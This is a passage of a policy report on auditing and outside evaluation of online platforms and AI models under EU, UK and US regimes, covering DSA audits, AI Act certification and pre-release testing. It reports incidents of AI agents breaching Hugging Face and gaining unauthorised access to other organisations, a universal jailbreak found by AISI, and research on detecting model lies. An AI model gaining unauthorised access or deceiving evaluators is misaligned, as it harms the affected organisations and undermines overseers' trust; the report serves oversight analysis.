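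Article 37 of the Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to pay for their own audits, and platforms also choose the auditor. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the detailed audit rules, requires the platform to check whether the auditor is independent and competent before hiring it. No public body accredits auditors for this work.

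To limit conflicts of interest, the Act bars an auditor from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit, and from charging a fee that depends on the result. The same auditor may serve a platform for ten years in a row, compared with three in Gujarat. But the basic conflict of interest is the same as in Gujarat before the reform, and the EU rules do not provide for routine backchecks.

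On paper, auditors have much stronger rights of access than in New York. A platform must give them all the data they need, including personal data, and let them question its staff and examine its algorithms, testing environments and premises. The regulation also lets auditors test the live service, for example by collecting posts automatically or trying to defeat a safeguard. They must test an algorithm if they have reasonable doubts about what the platform has told them, but otherwise they have some freedom to use other methods.

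### How auditors reach an opinion

Auditors reach one of three conclusions about each duty: positive, positive with comments, or negative. They must have "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level of confidence based on sufficient evidence. If they can't reach that level, they must explain why.

Auditors then give an overall opinion, which must be negative if their conclusion on even one duty is negative. This makes the overall opinion a poor guide to how well a platform complies. Suppose, for illustration, that a platform has 100 duties and a 1% chance of failing each one, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so it has about a 63% chance of receiving a negative overall opinion. Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes* puts the number of duties in the first audits at 178, although some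 apply only to certain kinds of service, such as marketplaces.

A platform whose audit report is not fully positive has one month to produce an implementation report explaining how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't and what it has done instead. A bad audit does not by itself lead to a fine. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, but only after its own investigation.

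The Commission receives the full audit report when the auditor finishes. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, the platform must publish the report within three months. The platform may first remove confidential information and anything that would endanger security or harm users. Some redactions are trivial. For example, the public copy of X's *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024) omits the name of the company's compliance contact. But the platform initially decides what counts as confidential, and only regulators can compare the public and full versions.

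### The results of the first two rounds

The auditors of the first 19 services had to finish by the end of August 2024, according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*. The services published the reports that November. The second round, a year later, produced 23 reports. The table uses figures from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG audits platforms under the Act, so it has an interest in showing that the audits work.

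| Overall opinion | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0 | 1 |
| Positive with comments | 1 | 1 |
| Negative | 16 | 19 |
| No overall opinion | 2 | 2 |

Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 negative reports in the first round of audits. That total probably includes the reports on the two services without an overall opinion, since Wikipedia was the only service with no negative conclusions that year.

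The conclusions on individual duties were much better. Between the two rounds, the positive share rose from 72% to 79%, and the negative share fell from 11% to 6%. However, these shares and the share that were positive with comments add up to 100% in both years, so KPMG appears to have left out duties on which the auditors reached no conclusion. This means the figures improve when an auditor replaces a negative conclusion with no conclusion, even if the platform hasn't improved.

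Averages also hide duties on which more platforms failed than before.

| Duty | Negative in 2024 | Negative in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people who report illegal content what the platform decided and how to challenge it | 15% | 43% |
| Stop processing reports from people who often file unfounded ones | 15% | 25% |
| Tell users the outcome of their complaints promptly | 15% | 24% |
| Give priority to reports from officially recognised organisations | 0% | 23% |
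| Publish complete figures on content moderation | 31% | 22% |
| Avoid manipulative design | 26% | 5% |
| Explain how recommender systems work | 13–25% | 0% |

Some of these changes may reflect the four new services or differences in how auditors tested. Wikipedia went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service. But its auditor gave one verdict on each article of the law, and KPMG applied that verdict to every duty in the article, so a single failure could count several times.

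The last row covers only the duty to disclose the main factors that determine what users see and to explain any options for changing them, so it does not show that recommender systems had become safe. Auditors commented that many platforms gave too little detail even about how they weighted these factors. Whether a recommender promotes harmful material falls under a different duty, to assess and reduce "systemic risks", with which auditors had the most difficulty.

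In the second round, auditors gave 32% of services a fully positive conclusion on identifying and assessing these risks, and 30% on reducing them. Most of the others received comments or no conclusion. Auditors reached no conclusion on risk reduction for 17% of services, on protecting children for 14%, and on giving researchers public data for 24%, usually because the Commission was already investigating the service. The auditor of Zalando, an online fashion shop, instead cited a lack of evidence.

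### X's three rounds

In *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, Albert (2025) reviewed all 19 reports and found that X was the only service whose first auditor gave it negative conclusions on systemic risk. The auditor, FTI Consulting, reported that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X told FTI that it had assessed the data risks separately but couldn't produce the assessment.

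X's policy was to leave more borderline posts online but show them to fewer people. FTI also criticised X for treating this policy only as a way to reduce risk, and expected it to consider whether leaving the posts online might also create risk.

X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing in its implementation report that the law was unclear and that the Commission, which had been investigating X since December 2023, might disagree with FTI. This was a reasonable argument for discussing the recommendations with the Commission, but a weak one for ignoring gaps such as the missing assessment.

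X then hired another auditor, BDO. X (2025) published this second audit, which covers 24 August 2024 to 30 June 2025. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of accounting firms that advises its members to withhold conclusions in many cases where the Commission is investigating the same duty. BDO followed this advice, and all the conclusions it reached were positive or positive with comments, but it gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. BDO also listed the EU's voluntary code on hate speech as part of the audit but gave no opinion on it.

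Albert suggests that X chose an auditor it could expect to withhold its opinion. X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, but as a result, the latest audit no longer includes FTI's criticisms, even though there is no sign that X fixed the problems.

In the third round, X had to account for the period when Grok produced sexualised images. According to Scott and Jahangir, X acknowledges in its 2026 risk assessment that AI can make such images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as something people make elsewhere and post on X. The third-round reports began to appear almost 11 months after AI Forensics published its count of Grok's images. Platforms must also assess risks before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks, so an auditor could ask whether X did so before it let users edit other people's photos.

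### Comparing the audits with the Commission's decisions

On 5 December 2025, shortly after X published BDO's audit, the Commission fined X €120 million. X had refused researchers access to public data and kept an incomplete, hard-to-use archive of advertisements. BDO had issued no negative conclusions on any duty, and no service received one on researchers' access in that round.

FTI's criticisms of X's risk management gave no warning of these breaches either, because they concerned different duties, which the Commission was still investigating when it fined X. In any case, FTI finished its audit in August 2024, eight months after the Commission opened its investigation. The Commission reached its decision 15 months after the audit.

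*EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine* (Corder, 2026) reports that the Commission fined AliExpress in July 2026 for failing to assess and reduce the risk of illegal goods such as unsafe toys and counterfeit clothing. KPMG, AliExpress's first auditor, had given no conclusion on these duties because the Commission was investigating the company's compliance with them. AliExpress disputes the size of the fine.

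| Service and duty | Auditor's conclusion | Commission's action |
|---|---|---|
| X: advertising archive and researchers' access | Nothing negative from BDO in 2025 | €120 million fine, December 2025 |
| X: systemic risks | Negative from FTI in 2024, none from BDO in 2025 | Still investigating in December 2025 |
| AliExpress: systemic risks | None from KPMG in 2024 | €550 million fine, July 2026 |
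| Temu: breaches similar to those of AliExpress | No published audit by December 2025 | €200 million fine, 2026 |

Temu, an online marketplace, joined the list only in May 2024, so it may not have missed its deadline for publication.

The Commission fined AliExpress almost three years after the company's duties began in August 2023, for conduct that continued until at least June 2025. An audit published in November 2024 could have warned shoppers 20 months before the fine if the auditor had been willing to reach a conclusion.

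These cases are not enough to calculate how often auditors give false passes. That would require duties on which both an auditor and the Commission had reached a conclusion, and the accounting firms' policy removes many of those from the audits. The Commission also investigates services it already suspects, so its cases are not a random sample of the duties that auditors have passed.

The Commission also acted on Meta without an overall opinion from the company's auditor, which gave none for Facebook or Instagram in 2025 because of the number of investigations. The Commission has since secured promises from Meta to make it easier to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions, according to its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

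### Why auditors withhold their conclusions

The European Contact Group argues that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. Albert thinks that auditors also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The regulation lets auditors withhold a conclusion when they lack assurance, but someone else's investigation does not by itself prevent them from gathering enough evidence. FTI reached conclusions about X during the same investigation. Albert cites the legal scholar Daniel Holznagel, who doubts that the law permits auditors to withhold conclusions because of an investigation. By December 2025, the Commission had not formally responded.

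The policy makes the audits least informative where there is the most reason for concern. An auditor could also withhold its conclusions for years, because the company can appeal against the Commission's decision and the auditor could wait until the courts have ruled.

### Who sets the benchmarks

The Act often uses words such as "timely" and "proportionate" without putting a number on them. The regulation requires a platform to tell the auditor which benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and the auditor then bases the audit criteria on them. For example, a platform might consider seven days a timely response to a report of illegal content and always meet that target. If the auditor finds the platform compliant by this benchmark but would prefer a faster response, the right conclusion is "positive with comments", which is still a pass.

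The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) criticises the first round of audits but counts the publication of these benchmarks among the round's useful results. Readers can at least see how demanding a platform's standard was and compare it with its competitors'. The Commission's regulation requires auditors to design their methods without influence from the platform and allows them to draw on Commission guidelines when they comment on a benchmark.

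In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on protecting children, which give auditors an outside standard. Most platforms now compare their own practices with the guidelines. FTI failed Pornhub on the duty to protect children in 2025 and 2026, and rejected the company's argument that checking every visitor's age would drive people to less safe sites. Pornhub kept FTI as its auditor after the first failure, so a critical auditor does not always lose the client, but Pornhub also kept refusing to check ages across its site.

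### The role of the large accounting firms

EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. These firms have experience with confidential records and enough staff to check well over a hundred duties in a year. The regulation lets them hire outside experts in algorithms or human rights. But because so few firms do the work, an agreement among them can shape the whole system, as their policy on investigations did.

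Albert also argues that the firms applied the habits of financial auditing. On systemic risk, they mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process and whether its paperwork matched the law. For example, several auditors recommended clearer policies on when to assess a new feature in advance, but did not say whether any particular feature had needed an assessment. Even FTI's criticisms of X were largely about missing steps in its procedures.

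KPMG partly agrees with this criticism. It describes the duties on systemic risk as broad and subjective and asks for more guidance. But the auditors could test more without new guidance. The regulation already allows them, for example, to set up accounts posing as 14-year-olds and record what the recommender system shows them. Dahlgren and Wagner (2025) compare other quantitative and qualitative methods for auditing these risks.

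Better tests would also make platforms' own figures more useful. Zornetta (2026) points out that transparency reports can guide policy only if someone can reliably verify them. Auditors found errors in these reports, including totals that did not match a platform's internal data. But KPMG and Albert both found that the audit reports often failed to explain clearly how the auditors had tested each duty.

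The Commission describes audits as one of several sources of information for its supervision, so it does not have to wait for them or accept their conclusions. This limits the damage from a lenient audit. The public has fewer other sources, and the audit reports are long and technical. Scott and Jahangir's publication, Tech Policy Press, has built a searchable library of the reports, but the two caution that the reports do not establish whether platforms are keeping users safe.

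## Certification and outside evaluation under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act borrows from product safety law, under which a manufacturer must show that a product, such as a lift or a heart monitor, meets legal requirements before selling it. EU law calls this process conformity assessment, and it differs from yearly platform audits, which examine services that people already use. The Act requires conformity assessment for "high-risk" AI systems, and in most cases the company that built the system (the provider) may carry it out alone.

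These duties do not start until December 2027, so nobody can yet measure how well the assessments work. The most useful evidence comes from medical devices, which the EU has certified in this way for decades. Companies that train general-purpose models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, follow separate rules that the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026.

### Which systems need an outside assessor

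A system is high-risk if the Act lists its use as sensitive, or if it is part of certain regulated products. Where the law requires an outside assessor, the assessor is a notified body, a private or public organisation that an EU state has authorised to certify products. The table combines the rules in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the start dates in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI.

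| High-risk system | Who assesses it | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, such as identifying faces in a crowd | A notified body, unless the provider has fully applied official standards and chooses to assess itself | 2 December 2027 |
| Seven other areas, including hiring, education, welfare, policing and migration | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts | Usually a notified body, under the product's own law | 2 August 2028 |

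Most high-risk uses need no outside assessor. The provider of a hiring tool like those in New York, or of a welfare-fraud model like Rotterdam's, could approve its own system.

A provider can also decide that a system on the list is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. New York's employers have similar discretion, but the EU provider must record its reasoning and register the system, so a regulator can at least identify which systems to check. The Act does not allow this exemption for systems that profile people.

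### The provider's own check

Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* reproduces the three steps of self-assessment. First, the provider confirms that its quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products, meets the Act's requirements. It then checks the AI system's technical documentation against the rules on matters such as training data, human oversight and accuracy. Finally, it checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation.

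The provider then signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark, which also appears on toys and electrical goods. No outsider has to read the documentation first. Fines for breaking the rules can reach €15 million or 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but they depend on a regulator discovering the violation.

### Assessment by a notified body

A notified body examines the same two things, the quality management system and the technical documentation, following the steps in *Annex VII*. The provider chooses the body and must declare that it has not made the same application to another one. This stops a provider from applying to several bodies at once and using the most favorable assessment.

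The assessor first examines the documentation and, where relevant, gets full access to the data used to train and test the system. It can ask for more evidence or further tests, and must run its own tests if the provider's are unsatisfactory. It may examine the trained model's internal parameters only after every other reasonable method has failed.

That last condition protects trade secrets, but it could let the kind of cheating for which Goyal and colleagues found deeper access decisive go undetected. A deceived assessor may see nothing wrong in the documents and so have no grounds to ask for access to the model.

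If the system passes, the notified body issues a certificate. If it fails, the provider cannot legally sell it, a far stronger consequence than a negative audit opinion on a platform. If the training data is at fault, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body later carries out periodic audits and may visit the provider's premises. It gives its audit report to the provider, and the procedure does not require anyone to publish it.

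### When a system changes

A system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that was not foreseen in the original assessment and that affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider predicted and documented in advance do not count.

Under the notified-body route, the provider must report any change that could affect compliance, and the body decides whether to extend the certificate to cover the change or require a new assessment. A provider that assesses itself makes this decision on its own. Certificates can last up to four years for biometric systems and five for products, so their accuracy depends heavily on whether providers report changes honestly.

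### Why most providers may assess themselves

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it argued that AI was developing quickly and that expertise in auditing it was only starting to accumulate. It expected regulators to catch problems after sale. The final Act limits outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can later extend it to the other seven areas, taking into account how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

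Assessors are in short supply. Taylor (2025) reports in *Euro Roundup* that Team-NB, an association of notified bodies for medical devices, warned that too few organisations could review AI devices. But self-assessment helps prolong the shortage, because firms have little reason to train auditors whom nobody has to hire. New York's law, despite its faults, drew at least 11 firms into auditing.

Other critics object to the way the Act classifies products. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, point out that AI in a product is high-risk only if the product already needed outside assessment. Adding AI may make a product more dangerous without changing its legal category. For example, custom-made diagnostic software can fall outside the high-risk rules even if its errors could kill a patient. The four researchers work for Germany's accreditation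 body, which vets certifiers and would have more work if the law required more certification, but their reading of the rules is easy to check.

Jacobs and colleagues also found that some product laws let assessors skip assessing the manufacturer's quality management system. The Omnibus, published a week after their article, largely closes this gap by requiring an assessment of the quality management system for high-risk AI in products.

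### Who authorises and pays notified bodies

A would-be notified body usually first seeks accreditation from a national public authority, which checks its competence and impartiality against international standards. A separate national authority then designates it and informs the Commission and the other EU states, according to *Notification*, a page from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. National authorities then supervise the body and can suspend or withdraw its designation. A notified body may not sell consultancy that compromises its independence.

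The provider pays the assessor, however, and can take its next product to a different one. Legal scholars have criticised this arrangement, which gives assessors the same motive for leniency that Gujarat's old system gave pollution auditors. A public regulator instead assesses biometric systems meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

The Omnibus adds another exception for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises directly. The provider applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can take it away if the body performs badly. The provider still pays for the assessment but no longer chooses who does it. This resembles the Gujarat reform, though without random assignment or backchecks. The exception will cover few systems, mainly biometric ones that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or runs within a very large platform.

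In March 2026, DEKRA (2026), a German testing company, announced that it was the first to gain accreditation for biometric AI under the Act, but this was not yet a designation. Team-NB predicted in May 2026 that designation procedures might not begin until early 2027, because the EU and its member states still had to adopt the necessary rules. If that forecast was right, no bodies had been designated for AI by late 2026.

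As a stopgap, the Omnibus lets notified bodies that already assess products such as medical devices also assess the AI in those products, if national authorities have checked the bodies' independence and relevant expertise. These bodies must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. From about 2001, it filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel described in its documents. The implants carried the CE mark because a German notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved their design and PIP's quality system.

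TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*. It did not examine PIP's business records or test the implants. A German patient who sued the certifier argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the switch. The French medicines regulator uncovered the fraud in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptures.

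The court ruled that EU law at the time did not generally require certifiers to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to act only if they had evidence that a device might not comply. A German court then rejected the patient's claim, while a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

The case does not prove that the failure happened because the manufacturer paid the certifier. PIP deliberately deceived its certifier, and a publicly funded inspector who announced every visit and tested nothing might also have missed the fraud. But a certifier that depends on its clients has little reason to check more intrusively than the law requires.

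In 2013 the Commission recommended surprise visits to manufacturers at least once every three years and tightened the supervision of notified bodies. A 2017 regulation required surprise audits of medical device makers at least once every five years, with tests on samples. Manufacturers still choose and pay the certifier. The stricter rules contributed to a shortage of certifiers, and in 2023 the EU gave manufacturers several more years to recertify older devices.

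The AI Act's own procedure requires periodic audits but, despite the main lesson from PIP, does not say that any must be unannounced. AI in medical devices will still face the surprise audits in the 2017 regulation. The software equivalent of PIP's fraud would be to show the assessor one version of a model and sell another. An assessor could detect this with little effort by comparing the certified files with those that customers receive, as long as the provider runs the system somewhere the assessor can inspect without warning.

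### Missing standards and the new dates

The Act's requirements are broad. For instance, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Official European standards are supposed to turn such terms into tests and procedures, and a provider that follows them is legally presumed to comply. The Commission asked Europe's standards organisations to finish the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

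*Who Oversees AI in the EU?* found that, a week before the August 2025 deadline, most national governments were also behind schedule in naming their AI authorities.

The European Parliament and Council cited both delays as reasons for postponing the high-risk duties. They postponed the duties for the listed uses, originally due to start in August 2026, by 16 months, and those for AI in products by a year. The Commission had wanted the start to depend on when standards were available, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, so the duties will begin even if the standards are still missing.

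Without completed standards, every provider of a biometric system would need a notified body, because providers can only choose self-assessment if they apply those standards. Providers in the other seven high-risk areas would have to assess themselves against the Act's general wording. Completing the standards will make assessments more consistent, but it will also allow more biometric systems to avoid outside assessment.

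A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the duties start can keep selling that type without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes, including some that might make the system safer. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

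### External evaluation of general-purpose models

The Act lets developers release general-purpose models without a certificate, but it requires those whose models pose "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The expectation that an outsider do the evaluation comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, not from the Act itself. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code for the Commission and published it in July 2025. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must show this another way.

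Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators need relevant expertise and adequate security, and signatories must give them enough access, information and time.

There are two exceptions. A company does not need outside evaluators if, for the risk in question, its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It may also go ahead without them if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. In that case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission to the AI Office.

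Both exceptions are reasonable in principle. Repeating every test on a slightly modified model would waste scarce expertise. But the company makes the initial judgement in each case and also selects the evaluator, so a company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could interpret "similarly safe" or "qualified" in its own favour.

The Code also asks companies to give some outside researchers free access after release and not to retaliate against them for testing in good faith or publishing the results. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2024.

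By August 2025, more than two dozen companies had signed the Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the commitments on outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act.

### The AI Office's powers and their first use

The AI Office can check companies' claims itself. It can demand documents and, if they are not enough to judge compliance, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and may demand access to the model, including its source code. It can ultimately restrict a model or take it off the EU market, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever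 is higher.

Such an evaluation would avoid the conflict of interest in most of the Act's other procedures, because the developer would neither choose nor pay the experts. But the Office has limited capacity. The responsible unit had 36 staff when its powers took effect on 2 August 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

The first test came from two security incidents that summer. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The Commission demanded information from both companies in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. The Office's questions covered security, monitoring and external evaluation.

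In November the Commission asked for more information, including how many incidents had occurred and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Stanciuc (2026) wrote on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was still studying the answers and could open formal investigations that month. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

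The steps reported so far are all requests for information, and none of these accounts mentions an appointed expert or a demand for access to a model. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and their supporters urged EU leaders to follow the requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They object that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

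## Government institutes that test models before release

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that examines new AI models, often before the public can use them. The two institutes test only the models that companies choose to show them, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model. Neither institute issues licences, so a developer can release a model whatever the testers find.

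### The two institutes

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 as part of its technology department, and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2025. Its staff measure what models can do, such as attack computer networks, and try to defeat the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. AISI relies on agreements with developers for access and publishes many of its results.

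Its American counterpart belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Biden administration created it, and the Trump administration renamed it twice, first as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and then, in 2026, as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is also the title of NIST's page about it. That page describes the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, a role that depends on good relations with the companies.

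NIST signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), these agreements did not cover every leading developer or require NIST to tell the public about its tests.

The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit relying mainly on direct evidence costs $1 million or more, so the center's whole budget would pay for ten at most. The center has also lacked stable leadership. One director lasted only days in April 2026, the next resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST is now filling in.

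By August, Congress was asking why the center had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. The center still issues other documents. NIST lists draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, which is open for comment until February 2027. It also lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August.

### The June executive order

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave security agencies the leading role in testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs them to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up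 to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", which could include operators of critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

The order rules out any compulsory licence or clearance, though Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* recounts that some officials had compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that must approve new drugs. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer could offer three days and still comply. Because the test covers only hacking, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

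The White House finished the detailed framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, the measures it would use or the start date, Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Test questions should be kept secret because developers could train their models on them, but this does not explain why the rules on access should be secret.

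The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, and that no outsider is there to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the work, because they do not depend on developers for money. Their assessment would take extra time, but many of these centers already have the staff and secure buildings to do it.

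### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Ten days after the president ruled out licensing, his administration forced Anthropic's newly released model, Fable 5, off the market. PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials on 12 June that researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards.

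The Commerce Department then told Anthropic to suspend access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, to Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). The administration lifted the ban a few weeks later. Fable 5 became widely available again, but Mythos 5 returned only to American organisations that the government had approved (Newsday, 2026).

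Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) argues that the administration had created the licensing regime it had disclaimed. The approved list for Mythos 5 resembles a licence, but a licensing system normally has published criteria and a test before release. Here the government acted after release, on a warning from another company. The episode shows that the American government can stop a model without giving its testing center the power to do so.

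### GPT-5.5, from test to release

OpenAI's release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows what voluntary testing can and cannot do. AISI tested both the model's hacking skills and OpenAI's safeguards. It found that GPT-5.5 was the most capable model at individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The model could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

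OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on safeguards to refuse dangerous requests from users it had not vetted, whereas Anthropic had kept Mythos, a model of similar ability, from the general public. After six hours of work, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, a technique that would let users get around OpenAI's safeguards.

OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. AISI could not properly test that version. OpenAI had no obligation to wait for AISI and decided to release the model.

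The test was still useful, because it exposed a serious flaw that OpenAI then worked to fix. But AISI's finding applied to safeguards that OpenAI had since changed, and a fix that blocks known jailbreaks may not block new ones. Transformer acknowledges that the new safeguards may be strong and that OpenAI also monitors requests and bans suspicious accounts, but objects that the public has only the company's word for this.

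AISI's findings were public within days of the release, while the EU's platform audits take more than a year. Developers could improve testing simply by agreeing to give testers the final version for a fixed number of days before launch. This would delay some releases but would not require a licensing law.

### Why short tests miss things

Testers had complained before about having too little time. In April 2025 METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems can work on their own, said it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and given the model only simple tools. It expected that o3 would have performed better with more testing effort. A rushed test can therefore make a model look less capable, and so less dangerous, than it is.

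A rushed test of safeguards can also produce a false pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts need an average of 30 hours to find a jailbreak and are no more likely to succeed in one hour than in the next. Their chance of finding it within t hours is

1 − e^(−t/30).

Testers at a government institute would have a 28% chance of finding a way around a model's safeguards in ten hours of work, and an 86% chance in 60 hours. Finding nothing in ten hours is therefore only weak evidence that the safeguards work, and criminals can keep trying for months after the release.

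### Access, data and computing power

More time is of limited use to testers who lack the right access or equipment. Goyal and colleagues used small neural networks as auditors to measure how much access, data and network size each help. They ran each combination 64 times. At the lowest level of access, the auditor saw only a model's answers. At higher levels, it could also see the model's numerical confidence in an answer and then its internal layers, one by one.

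For the two detection tasks, the researchers scored the auditor by how often it would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Models audited | Effect of more access | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01–0.03 | Error falls by 0.04–0.10 with larger auditing networks |
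| Detect when a developer substitutes the answer to another input | 1,500 small classifiers | Average score rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 | Helps up to about 100 queries per model |
| Detect lies | 4 large language models | First internal layer adds 0.13 to the score, later ones 0.01 or less each | Adds 0.17 without internal access, 0.06 with it |

An auditor who sees only a yes-or-no answer cannot tell whether the developer has substituted it, no matter how many queries they make. In detecting lies, extra data could partly make up for missing access. An auditor with 3,000 conversations but no access to the model's internal layers scored 0.90, slightly below the 0.92 scored by an auditor with 100 conversations and access to one layer. An auditor with 3,000 conversations and access to that layer scored 0.98.

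These high scores applied only to the kind of lie the auditor had trained on, where a user's question came with instructions to deceive. On other kinds, such as a model denying knowledge it had, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 even with full access and the most data. More data often made the results worse, perhaps because the auditor learned quirks of the training examples. An institute with excellent access and a detector that works well in the laboratory could therefore still miss a new kind of deception.

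The best level of access also varied by model. The auditor scored 0.78 on a Mistral model and 0.91 on a Google model when it had only the text of their replies. A law that set one level of access for all models might give auditors too little access for some audits and more than necessary for others.

A larger auditing network made little difference to lie detection, but other tests need a great deal of computing power. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and alter, OpenAI wanted to know how dangerous a criminal could make it through further training. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few outside organisations could run such an experiment, so the company ran it and asked outsiders to review the method. The reviewers got OpenAI to change the method, but they still had to rely on the company's own experiments.

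OpenAI also describes giving outside testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the model's written reasoning. This is more than black-box access, but it does not include the internal layers that were useful in the experiments on lies and substituted answers.

### Models that recognise a test

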